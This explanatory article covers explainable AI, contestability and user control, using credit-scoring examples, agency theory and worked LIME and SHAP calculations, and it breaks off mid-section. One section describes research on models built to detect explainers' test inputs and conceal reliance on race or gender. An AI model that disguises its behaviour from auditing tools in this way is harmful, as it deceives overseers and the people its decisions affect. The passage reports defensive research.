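# Explainable AI, contestable AI and user control: how far transparency and contestability protect human agency

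## Automated decisions and the people they affect

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or to shape the decisions that others make about them. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employment agencies to sort job-seekers, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and websites to choose what each visitor sees. Some of these systems run without anyone looking at individual cases. Others produce a recommendation for an official or a doctor, who may or may not follow it.

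Explainable AI, contestable AI and user control are responses to the position that automated decision systems put people in. Explainable AI provides information about why a system gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Contestable AI lets people challenge a decision on stated grounds and get it changed if they are right. User control lets people change how a system behaves towards them. Advocates of all three appeal to human agency, which is roughly the ability to form one's own aims and bring about results by acting on them.

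### From features to a decision

Many systems assess people by giving each person a score. A model is a rule for computing this score from recorded facts about the person, called features. The decision maker, the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the result, then sets a threshold, which is the score at which the decision changes from no to yes.

Take a lender whose model has two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros:

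score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The lender approves applicants who score 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 2 × 30 − 3 × 8 = 36, so the lender refuses.

Anyone can read this model. Its weights are 2 and 3, so each extra thousand euros of income adds 2 points and each extra thousand of debt subtracts 3, for every applicant, whatever else is in the file. The complete explanation for the refusal is that the applicant gained 60 points for income and lost 24 for debt, which left them 4 points short.

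The weights usually come from data, but the threshold is a policy choice. To find the weights, an analyst collects the files of past borrowers, notes who repaid, and runs a fitting procedure that finds the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who didn't. The threshold depends on how many bad loans the lender will accept for the sake of the good ones, and the analyst cannot work that out from the files. If the lender lowered the threshold to 35, the same applicant with 36 points would get the loan.

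The German credit bureau SCHUFA has a real score that works much like this one. SCHUFA collects records of contracts and payments and supplies lenders and shops with assessments of them. It says it stores data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by the German consumer federation vzbv. In March 2026 it introduced a score from 100 to 999 that people can calculate themselves by adding up their points for twelve criteria. The older calculation drew on about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. Under SCHUFA's *payment disruption criteria*, a person with no payment default on file gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years. While a default is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only informs the company that asked.

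SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The arithmetic is open, but complaints soon followed. vzbv reviewed cases that people had brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts felt wronged by his score of 695. Another wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, but SCHUFA would do so only if he provided a certificate he would have to pay for. A third person asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" vzbv selected striking cases and states that they cannot show how common such problems are. They do show that people who can see the points may still want to know why a criterion counts or how to get a wrong entry corrected.

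Customers can also add up all twelve published criteria without learning what total a bank required, because banks combine the score with other data and make their own decisions. For now, many customers will not encounter the new score. SCHUFA, in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, put the share of client companies using it at around 25 percent, and the changeover runs to the end of 2028.

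### Why large learned models cannot be read directly

Other lenders have moved towards models with no points table to publish. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. The model takes in 291 conventional features, such as average spending and credit-bureau scores, along with the customer's raw transactions. The software breaks each transaction into tokens, small units that represent whether money came in or went out, which of 21 bands the amount falls into, the month, day and weekday, and fragments of the written description. A neural network turns this sequence of tokens into a list of numbers, and a second network combines that list with the 291 features to produce the score.

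Nubank's system learned from past data how much a late-night purchase or a run of small transfers should count, without anyone at the company writing it down. The engineers first trained the network to predict the next token in customers' histories. They then adjusted the whole system on 203 million rows of past data to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The team tested networks with 24 million and 330 million parameters, which are adjustable numbers like the 2 and the 3 in the small loan model.

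The network is harder to explain than the loan model, and its size is only part of the reason. Each weight in the loan model applies to a named fact and has the same effect for everyone, whereas no parameter in the network stands for income or debt. The network passes a customer's history through 24 layers, each of which recombines the numbers for every token with the numbers for the tokens before it. The effect of one purchase therefore depends on the rest of the history and can differ from one customer to the next. Seeing all 330 million parameters would not help a person understand why the bank had refused a higher credit limit.

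A model from Revolut, another digital bank, shows the same thing in a different way. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of up to a billion parameters on the records of 26 million customers in 111 countries, covering payments, trading, communications and movements within the app. The network condenses each customer's record into a list of numbers, and the researchers report that a simple linear model using that list performs well at tasks such as credit scoring. A linear model is a weighted sum, such as 2 × income − 3 × debt. Here, though, the network calculates the quantities in the sum and they have no names, so a customer can learn nothing from their weights. The published results come from Revolut's internal benchmarks and do not establish that the bank decides loans this way.

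This kind of opacity differs from secrecy. A lender that hides a simple formula can publish it, but even the owner of a large network, who has every parameter, lacks a readable account of how it works. Modern large language models belong to the same family of networks. Interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who aim to explain these models, write on the front page of the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

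Braithwaite and colleagues report that the network brought a relative improvement of 1.25 percent in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who pays. An AUC of 0.80, for example, would rise to 0.81. The team puts this at three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade, and with 100 million customers, small differences in ranking affect a large amount of money. The previous model added up the results of many small decision trees over the hand-made features. It was easier to inspect than a network, but a customer could not have worked it out on paper, as they could with the lender's formula above.

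### Decision subjects and users

People encounter these systems as decision subjects or as users. A decision subject is a person about whom an automated system makes or shapes a decision, such as the loan applicant with 36 points. A user works with a system directly, like a doctor who enters a patient's data into a diagnostic aid and reads off the likely diseases. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles, which also include the people who build a system, those whose data went into it and those who audit it. They argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without specifying to whom.

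The doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ignore the aid's suggestion, and so needs help telling when the aid is reliable. The loan applicant has no such choice, because the lender has already acted on the score. The applicant may not have known that the software existed. A rejected applicant wants to know why, whether the facts behind the decision were right, and what can still be done. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) makes a similar distinction: people who decide with the help of AI need to trust it the right amount, while those whose lives it affects need to contest the outcome or seek recourse, which means finding out what they could change to get a better one next time.

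Information that helps the person using a system can be nearly useless to the person it affects. Suppose the diagnostic aid misses one tumour in ten. A doctor who knows this can look harder when the aid finds nothing, but the average doesn't help a patient whose tumour the aid has already missed. The interests of the two groups can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk rating, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

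Both positions can occur around a single system. Between 2015 and 2021, a private company developed a model for the Austrian public employment service that computed each job-seeker's short-term and long-term chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. According to *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), the scores were to go to the job-seeker's counsellor, who would use them to choose what support to offer. As the user, the counsellor could override the model's grouping of a job-seeker but had to give a reason, while the job-seeker had no comparable power. The service never ran the system live and put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections.

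Schmude and colleagues used this system, and a wristband that raises an alarm when an old person falls, to find out what people want to know. They gave 24 people with little knowledge of AI half an hour to ask anything they liked before voting on whether to adopt one of the two systems. The researchers then compared the questions with an existing list from AI developers and designers. The list covered most of what participants asked about training data, outputs and errors, but nothing in it matched their questions about the setting: what the system was for, who was responsible for it, how someone could misuse it, and whether it was right to deploy it at all. People who saw high risks asked more about the intention behind a system, and people who saw low risks asked more about how it ran. The sample was small and mixed job-seekers and retired people with counsellors and care workers, and none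 of them was facing a real decision about themselves. The study therefore gives evidence of the range of questions people have, but only weak evidence of how decision subjects as a group differ from users.

One person can also be both the user of a system and the person it affects. Someone who plans a drive with a navigation app operates the system, decides on the route and is affected by the result. Someone who scrolls through a feed or consults a chatbot is a user too, but the system is also selecting what they see, partly from records of their past activity.

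### Where the three remedies came from

Explanation has the longest history within AI. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because its makers had written them by hand. Models learned from data had no such list, and in the mid-2010s explainable AI grew into a research field that tried to supply a substitute. LIME, one of its best-known methods, dates from 2016 and uses a simple model to approximate a complicated one near a single case. Two years later, Tomsett and colleagues called interpretability a "hot topic" and attributed the interest to more complex models, their wider use and new data laws.

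People could appeal against officials' decisions long before computers existed, but contestability became an aim of software design only in about 2017, when Hirsch and colleagues proposed it as a design principle. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) gives their reason, which is that people whom a system's output might affect should have a chance to correct errors and record disagreement. The legal scholar Marco Almada later argued for "contestability by design", in which those affected help to shape a system from the start so that fewer of them need to challenge it later. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) separates two activities that the word has covered. One is an expert questioning and correcting a tool while working with it, and the other is an appeal against a result by a decision subject, who may never use the software. For example, if the lender's file still lists 2,000 euros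 that the applicant has already repaid, the true debt is 6 and the true score is 42, so an appeal would show that the refusal was a mistake under the lender's own rule.

The idea of user control comes from the older field of human-computer interaction. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman used the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. Feed settings and standing instructions to chatbots are based on the same ideal, but AI research has only partly adopted it. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on how people interact with AI. They found that most studies stop at explaining AI to people, some let people contest it, and only a handful let them change how it works. The studies of active interaction were also concentrated in education,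 leisure and sport, where little is at stake, and neglected areas such as healthcare.

Raees and colleagues treat explainability, contestability and user control as steps towards a more active role for people. That order suits users better than people the system makes decisions about. A listener can reasonably tell a music service to play less jazz, but no lender will let applicants decide how much their debt counts, and a credit score that applicants could set would no longer measure their credit risk.

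The question for each remedy is therefore whether it gives a person a say, and over what. A loan applicant could have a say over the facts in the file, the weights of 2 and 3, the threshold of 40, or the lender's choice to use a score at all. The applicant might learn about all of these without being able to change any, or might get a wrong debt corrected while the rule stays the same. Someone who uses a diagnostic aid, a feed or a chatbot could have a say over what the system shows or suggests, what it keeps on record about them, and how much they still judge for themselves.

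## What human agency is and what it takes to have control

A person who has a say over a loan, a diagnosis or a feed has some control over it, but control is only part of what people mean by human agency. Writers on AI often use "agency", "autonomy" and "control" interchangeably, though a person can have one without another. For example, someone can operate a device perfectly while pursuing an aim that an advertiser planted, or know exactly what they want and have no means of getting it.

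### Agency, autonomy and control

*Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) defines an agent as someone who intentionally brings about effects by acting. Both the intention and the effect matter. An applicant who gets a loan because a clerk swapped two files has not exercised agency, because the loan came by luck, not through the applicant's own action. Nor has an applicant who writes a complaint that nobody opens, because the complaint has no effect.

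Agency in this sense depends on several abilities. Bandura lists forethought (making plans and picturing where they will lead), self-reactiveness (holding one's own conduct to a standard and adjusting it) and self-reflectiveness (examining whether one's reasoning is sound and one's abilities are equal to the task). People can also exercise agency through others or together with them. A loan applicant can pay off a debt, but can also get a consumer organisation to take up the case, which Bandura calls proxy agency, or join forces with other applicants, which he calls collective agency. Proxy and collective agency matter a lot because few people have direct control over how a bank or a public office works.

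Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on beliefs, values and reasons that are one's own. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values do not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency, for Prunkl, means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options to choose from. Agency in the full sense also includes forming one's own aims, which Prunkl places under authenticity. The division helps explain why policy documents that all invoke autonomy recommend such different measures. A ban on manipulative feeds protects authenticity, while a rule that passengers must be able to override a driverless car protects agency, and neither could replace the other.

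*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) separates four meanings of "autonomy": a capacity, the exercise of that capacity, success in governing oneself, and a right. A rejected loan applicant still has the capacity and exercised it by applying, but did not succeed. Whether the lender also violated a right is a separate question.

Control is narrower than agency because it always concerns a particular thing. A person controls a result to the extent that it depends on their choices and they can steer it towards what they want. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, name four factors that determine how much control someone has: whether any relevant action is open to them, how their actions relate to the outcome, whether they can predict what an action will do, and whether they can trace an outcome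 to its cause. The loan applicant who fell 4 points short could get approved by paying off 2,000 euros of debt, which would add 6 points. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the applicant can still do this and it would still work, but they could not predict that and would hit on it only by luck.

People mostly turn to a lender or an employment office as a step towards something else. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone who counts on a loan to buy a car, on the car to reach a well-paid job, and on the job to support a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. In a New Jersey study cited in the paper, 42 percent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 percent of those reported being unable to find another. Long plans make sense only where people can foresee what might go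 wrong and put it right. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore argue that a planned life requires a standing power to get bad decisions reversed, not just the reversal of one bad decision. They call this power recourse, using the word more broadly than for finding out what to change before the next application.

A person can also be autonomous in one part of life and not in another. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's own actions within a field of skill. Its two components are skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and the ability to form values in that field that are really one's own. A doctor who comes to rely on a diagnostic aid might lose autonomy in diagnosis but keep it elsewhere.

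Competence in this account includes a sense of how well one is doing. A doctor who feels unsure slows down and looks again. If a decision aid makes the work feel smooth while its suggestion is wrong, that doubt never arises, and the doctor is less competent at that moment even though their medical knowledge is intact. Buijsman and colleagues similarly argue that a person's values can change without any loss of autonomy, but that the person must be able to notice the change, because otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are.

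### Five conditions

These accounts lead to five conditions for having control over a system that decides, advises or selects, and for keeping it:

1. The person knows that a system is acting.
2. The person understands what drives it.
3. The person has a way to answer, such as an appeal, a setting or an instruction.
4. The answer can change the result.
5. The person keeps the competence to judge for themselves.

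Nobody can form an intention about a system they have never heard of, so Bandura's definition requires people to know the system exists. Forethought, predicting outcomes and tracing them all require some understanding of what drives the system. People also need a way to respond, which is what Adenuga and Dodge mean by a relevant action and part of what Prunkl means by a meaningful option. The response must be able to change the result, because an agent produces effects rather than just trying to. People also need competence, which follows from the self-reflectiveness in Bandura's definition and from Buijsman and colleagues' account of skill.

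All five conditions can be met to different degrees, and a person can sometimes get a result without meeting every one. A loan applicant whose file still lists a repaid debt might appeal without knowing what went wrong or understanding the model, and a clerk who checks the file could find the error and approve the loan. But someone who appeals without knowing what went wrong cannot judge whether they have a good case or tell the clerk which entry to check.

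The conditions also don't require the person to win. If the applicant's file is correct, a fair appeal ends in a second refusal. The applicant still had some control over the decision, because a real mistake would have led to a different answer. This control extends to whether the lender applies its rule correctly, but not to the rule itself.

### A prisoner, an administrator and a dial

Suppose a court sentences a man to six years in prison and fully explains why, including how much weight it gave each fact and what rule it used to set the number of years. He cannot appeal. He knows who decided and why, and he can judge the reasoning as well as anyone and may even find a mistake in it. But he still has no control over the sentence, because he has no way to challenge it.

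Knowing the reasons still lets the prisoner plan around a release date and tell his family what happened, so he has more agency over the rest of his life than a prisoner who knows nothing. If an office also accepted his written appeal but filed it without acting on it, he would have a way to respond, but no more control over his sentence, because his response could not change it.

Suppose a town's administrator has learned from long observation what each resident wants. The administrator takes no instructions, but every wish comes true, usually before anyone mentions it. By Bandura's definition the residents are not agents in the matter, because what they get varies with what they want but does not come from anything they do.

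The residents also depend on the administrator staying benevolent. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, one that keeps providing a benefit when circumstances change. People value a friend above someone who happens to favour them today, because a friend would still be there if things went badly. The residents have no such assurance, and they could do nothing if the administrator turned against them. Stipulating that the benevolence will never fail would answer this worry, but the residents would still do nothing to bring about what they get.

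Wishes can also conflict. A resident who craves a cigarette but wants to give up smoking cannot tell the administrator which wish to honour. Feeds create the same problem when they keep people watching for longer than they would approve of on reflection. Residents who never have to choose also get little practice at choosing. Still, agency is one good among several, so someone might reasonably prefer this town to one with elections but bad drains.

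In the last case, an office worker has a thermostat dial beside her desk that is not connected to anything. When she feels cold she turns it up, and the building's heating usually warms the room within half an hour, as it would have if she had left the dial alone. She is content and believes that she sets the temperature.

### Feeling in control and being in control

The office worker would probably report having plenty of control on a questionnaire. As Adenuga and Dodge point out, self-reports measure only how much agency people perceive, which is a stand-in for how much they have. A study that asks participants how far they agree with "I felt in control" therefore measures their feeling of control.

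To find out whether someone is in control, a researcher has to vary what the person does and see whether the result changes. For the dial, the researcher could have the person turn it up on ten random days and leave it alone on ten others, then compare the temperatures. For the lender, an auditor could submit appeals about files with known errors and count how many the lender corrects. Both tests take more work than giving people a questionnaire.

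Feeling in control also affects whether people act. Bandura argues that people who do not believe their actions can have an effect have little reason to act, or to persist when things get difficult. An appeals office that corrects every error reported to it will protect few people if most assume that complaining is useless.

The opposite mistake, believing that a control works when it doesn't, can also do harm. Adenuga and Dodge see a limited place for "illusory agency", their term for controls that do nothing, such as the close-door buttons in some lifts. They mention an experiment in which having controls left social media users more satisfied, whether or not the controls worked. To avoid deceiving people, they would allow such controls only where little is at stake and only alongside real ones. The second restriction matters even for the heating dial, because a dummy control can keep people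 from looking for one that works. On the day the heating breaks down, the office worker turns the dial and waits when she should be ringing the caretaker.

To assess authenticity, however, researchers have to ask people. Prunkl notes that watching what users do cannot establish whether a system manipulates them, and proposes testing whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect. For example, researchers can learn from viewing records that someone watched videos for four hours, but only that person can tell them whether they wanted to spend the evening that way.

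### Why explanation is at most a first step

Adenuga and Dodge argue that an explanation is only "one of several possible first steps" towards agency, although designers of explainable AI often assume that explanations give people more of it. In their account, a person thinks ahead, acts, and observes the outcome. An explanation helps the person think ahead and choose a more effective action next time, but it does not give them a way to act or ensure that their action affects the outcome.

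They illustrate degrees of agency with a Rube Goldberg cartoon in which lifting a soup spoon sets off a chain of strings, a toucan and a rocket that ends with a napkin wiping the diner's mouth. The diner has the most agency when wiping by hand, less when starting the machine with a button, and the least when the machine runs every time the spoon goes up. With a full explanation of the strings and the toucan, the diner would know when to expect the napkin but would still have no choice about how hard it wipes.

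The first step can be experimentation rather than an explanation. Some people learn how a system works by trying things out, and Adenuga and Dodge suggest giving these "tinkerers" controls with visible effects. That works for a music listener, who can skip twenty songs in a minute, but a loan applicant can hardly submit twenty trial applications to see which ones succeed, and so depends more on an explanation.

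When people can act on an explanation, they can also test it by acting. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga, 2024), a later summary of the argument, describes the relationship as two-way. Suppose the lender has told the applicant that each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by 3 points. If repaying 2,000 euros raises the score by only 1 point with everything else unchanged, then the explanation was wrong or the lender has changed its rule. The prisoner cannot check the court's reasons in this way.

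Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, propose judging explanations by what people can do in response. They reviewed 11 survey papers, sorted the information in explanations into ten categories, and listed the actions that the literature connects with each. Many of these were changes of mind, such as gaining confidence in a system, which Mansi and Riedl count as actions while acknowledging that this is unusual. They found only seven distinct things to do within the interface, such as asking for more information, and six outside it, such as contesting the decision or requesting an audit. These counts come from the research literature and don't show what people do in practice. Counting changes of mind as actions makes the standard too easy to meet, since even a prisoner would be acting when he grasped the reasons for his sentence. The lists of things people can do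 within and outside the interface are a better guide to control.

An explanation that looks bad in public can lead to change because people act on what they learn, often together, and put pressure on whoever gave it. Adenuga and Dodge describe how the delivery service Shipt replaced a pay formula that its workers could follow with an opaque algorithm. Workers anonymously sent in screenshots of their payment histories, and an outside tool combined them to calculate how pay had changed. Adenuga and Dodge report that similar events at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to a new pay and tipping model and a class-action lawsuit. Because the Shipt workers had a way of acting collectively, they could produce an explanation that the company had not given them.

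### Handing a task to a machine

People often choose automation, and that choice can be an exercise of agency. Someone who lets a navigation app pick the route has made a decision and has more time for other things. Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* that delegating a task, to a person or a machine, is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and informed. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he likes. She has not given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought.

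It is harder to say that Sarah acted voluntarily if she had no time to shop and no one else to ask. Prunkl does not think that such dependence alone shows a lack of autonomy, because everyone depends on electricity and on other people, and hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. The test is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This leaves much to judgement, but it does rule out the idea that a person loses autonomy simply because a machine works without supervision.

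Control also depends on being able to take the task back. Prunkl mentions a "decide-to-delegate" model, proposed by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, in which people choose which decisions to hand over and can reverse that choice. The case of the benevolent administrator would be quite different if the residents had appointed them and could dismiss them at any time. Sarah can shop for herself next week, but a person who has relied on a system for years may formally have the same freedom and no longer know how to do the task, or how to tell when the system is doing it badly.

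Some loss of skill is acceptable, because giving up one skill can serve a person's larger aims. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who gradually loses the ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an AI assistant than they ever did alone. Buijsman and colleagues consider it much more problematic to lose autonomy in making decisions or control over one's own values. This may be because people need those abilities to decide what to delegate and to notice when delegating no longer serves them.

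The defence of delegation applies to people who hand over their own tasks, such as a driver using a navigation app or, within limits, a doctor using a diagnostic aid. The doctor's choice also affects a patient who may have had no part in it. Floridi and Cowls write that humans should decide what to delegate, but Prunkl observes that it is unclear whether "humans" means users, operators, citizens or everyone. In the loan example, the lender chose to hand the decision to a model and can take it back, but the applicant delegated nothing. Prunkl counts automated loan decisions among the cases that can undermine autonomy, because a refusal can seriously narrow a person's choices in life.

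## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the system

The small lender can explain a refusal by showing the applicant its formula. A bank that uses a large neural network, which people cannot read directly, has to offer a post-hoc explanation instead, which software computes afterwards. The usual form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The most common methods are LIME and SHAP, which together have over 100,000 citations, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

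In their general form, both methods feed the model altered versions of a case and record how the output changes, so they don't need access to the model's internal workings.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

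1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, the software deletes words; for a photograph, it greys out patches; for a table of numbers, it can add random noise.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it lies to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs and read off its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

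Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original case, z is one of the copies and f is the model being explained. The squared term is the error g makes on a copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits g to a few features.

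For the loan applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8, LIME might try variations such as an income of 32 with the same debt (score 40) and a debt of 6 with the same income (score 42). The only weighted sum that fits all these scores has the coefficients 2 and −3, so LIME recovers the lender's formula exactly.

Explaining a score is harder when the model has a sudden drop. Suppose the lender takes off another 20 points from anyone whose debt exceeds 10 thousand euros. If the copies have debts between 7 and 9 thousand, LIME still reports −3 per thousand euros. If they have debts of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 thousand and are weighted equally, the best straight line has a slope of −5. Both figures correctly summarise a stretch of the model, but nothing in the applicant's file determines which stretch to use. That depends on the σ chosen by whoever runs the software.

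LIME has proved useful to people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted forum posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94 percent of the time on test data. For one post, LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. The classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

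### Shapley values: dividing up a score

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features. The calculation starts from the score one would expect without knowing anything about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much each one moves the expected score, and averages these movements over every possible order. For feature i the formula is:

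φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected score once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in the expected score when i is revealed after them.

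Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 35 and a debt of 5, and so a score of 2 × 35 − 3 × 5 = 55. Revealing that this applicant's income is 30 lowers the expected score to 45, and then revealing that the debt is 8 lowers it to 36. Revealing the debt first lowers it to 46, and then revealing the income lowers it to 36. Either way, income contributes −10 and debt contributes −9, which together account for the drop from 55 to 36. For a weighted sum, these contributions can be calculated directly by multiplying each weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which gives 2 × (30 − 35) = −10 for income and −3 × (8 − 5) = −9 for debt.

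This calculation assumes that the features are independent, but in reality an applicant's income is often related to their debt. Suppose that applicants with an income of 30 have an average debt of only 4, and that applicants with a debt of 8 have an average income of 41. Revealing the income first now lowers the expected score from 55 to 2 × 30 − 3 × 4 = 48, and then revealing the debt lowers it by another 12. Revealing the debt first raises the expected score from 55 to 2 × 41 − 3 × 8 = 58, because people with such debts usually earn well, and then revealing the low income lowers it by 22. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes −14.5 and debt −4.5.

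Both calculations use the same lender's formula, and each produces numbers that add up to 36. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the way that allows for related features, then offer independence as an assumption that simplifies the computation. An applicant who reads that debt lowered their score by 9 points will not usually know that the figure depends on whether independence was assumed. Both figures compare the applicant with an average person, not with the threshold of 40, so neither is advice.

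Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. They add up to the model's output, they are zero for missing features, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. For the 291 conventional features in Nubank's credit model, the number of feature sets to consider has 88 digits. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore uses only a sample of the sets. Rawal and colleagues estimate that explaining one prediction typically takes 500 extra runs of the model with SHAP and 5,000 with LIME.

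### What faithfulness means

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides this into three requirements: the explanation should include only features that influenced the output, omit only features that did not, and cover the model's whole rationale. An unfaithful explanation may leave a person worse off than no explanation, because they will plan around something false.

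Anyone can check an attribution for the small loan model against its formula, but there is usually nothing to check a large network's attributions against, because people use explainers on models they cannot read. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect signs that an attribution is wrong.

An explanation can be true to the model and still mislead about the decision. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP ranked an applicant's earlier default sixteenth out of seventeen features, which suggests that it hardly mattered. But the model relied heavily on a loan grade that the lender had based partly on the applicant's credit history, so the default had already counted against the applicant through the grade. A letter explaining the decision from the SHAP attributions would leave the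 default out.

### Explainers that disagree

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, at least one of the explanations may be a poor guide to the model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan refusal where two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusal.

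Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, which had twenty features, than on records of American defendants, which had seven. On news texts, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the image. They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

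Newer work has found the same pattern. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. In a credit example in *XALIGN* (2026), three methods agreed on the length and size of the loan but only partly on the applicant's age. Some of the variation is noise, because KernelSHAP and LIME both sample at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that running either one twice on the same case gives different numbers.

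*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities and "it would be strange if they agreed". A case from Rawal and colleagues supports this. A model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5 percent chance of diabetes. SHAP showed the patient's age raising the estimate, while Rawal and colleagues' method showed it lowering it. SHAP measures how the output changes on average when age changes from a typical value to the patient's. The other method measures how much someone should change their guess about the output after learning the patient's age. The two figures for the applicant's debt, −9 and −4.5, differ for a similar reason.

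The reply shows that the methods do not contradict each other, but it does little to help someone who has been refused a loan. The lender chooses the method, and the applicant receives one list, probably without being told which quantity it contains.

### Models built to fool the explainer

An organisation can go further and design its model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on invented cases, many of which look nothing like real people. They trained a detector to tell real cases from invented ones and built it into a model. When the detector classified a case as real, the model decided by race alone, or by gender alone in the credit data. When the detector classified a case as invented, the model used a harmless feature instead.

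The explanations from LIME and SHAP mostly reflected the harmless behaviour. On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important in every test case, and SHAP stopped ranking race first in 84 percent of them. On the German credit data the figures were 91 and 85 percent. In one defendant's LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, although race still decided the outcome. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. The disguised models matched the openly discriminatory ones on only 75 to 91 percent of test cases, so some real decisions changed too.

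The experiment shows what a dishonest lender could do, but it doesn't measure how many do it. Later defences have not removed the weakness in principle. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that such disguises remain possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. The review still describes audits of explanations as useful in practice, but an applicant has no means of carrying one out.

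### When an explanation carries any information

Even when an honest organisation computes attributions perfectly, recipients may be unable to learn anything from them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues analyse this problem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, revised from a 2025 version). They assume the recipient already knows the kind of model in use and its output for one case. Many possible models fit that knowledge. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases, beyond what the recipient could infer from the output alone. By this standard, "your score is 36 because your score is 36" is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

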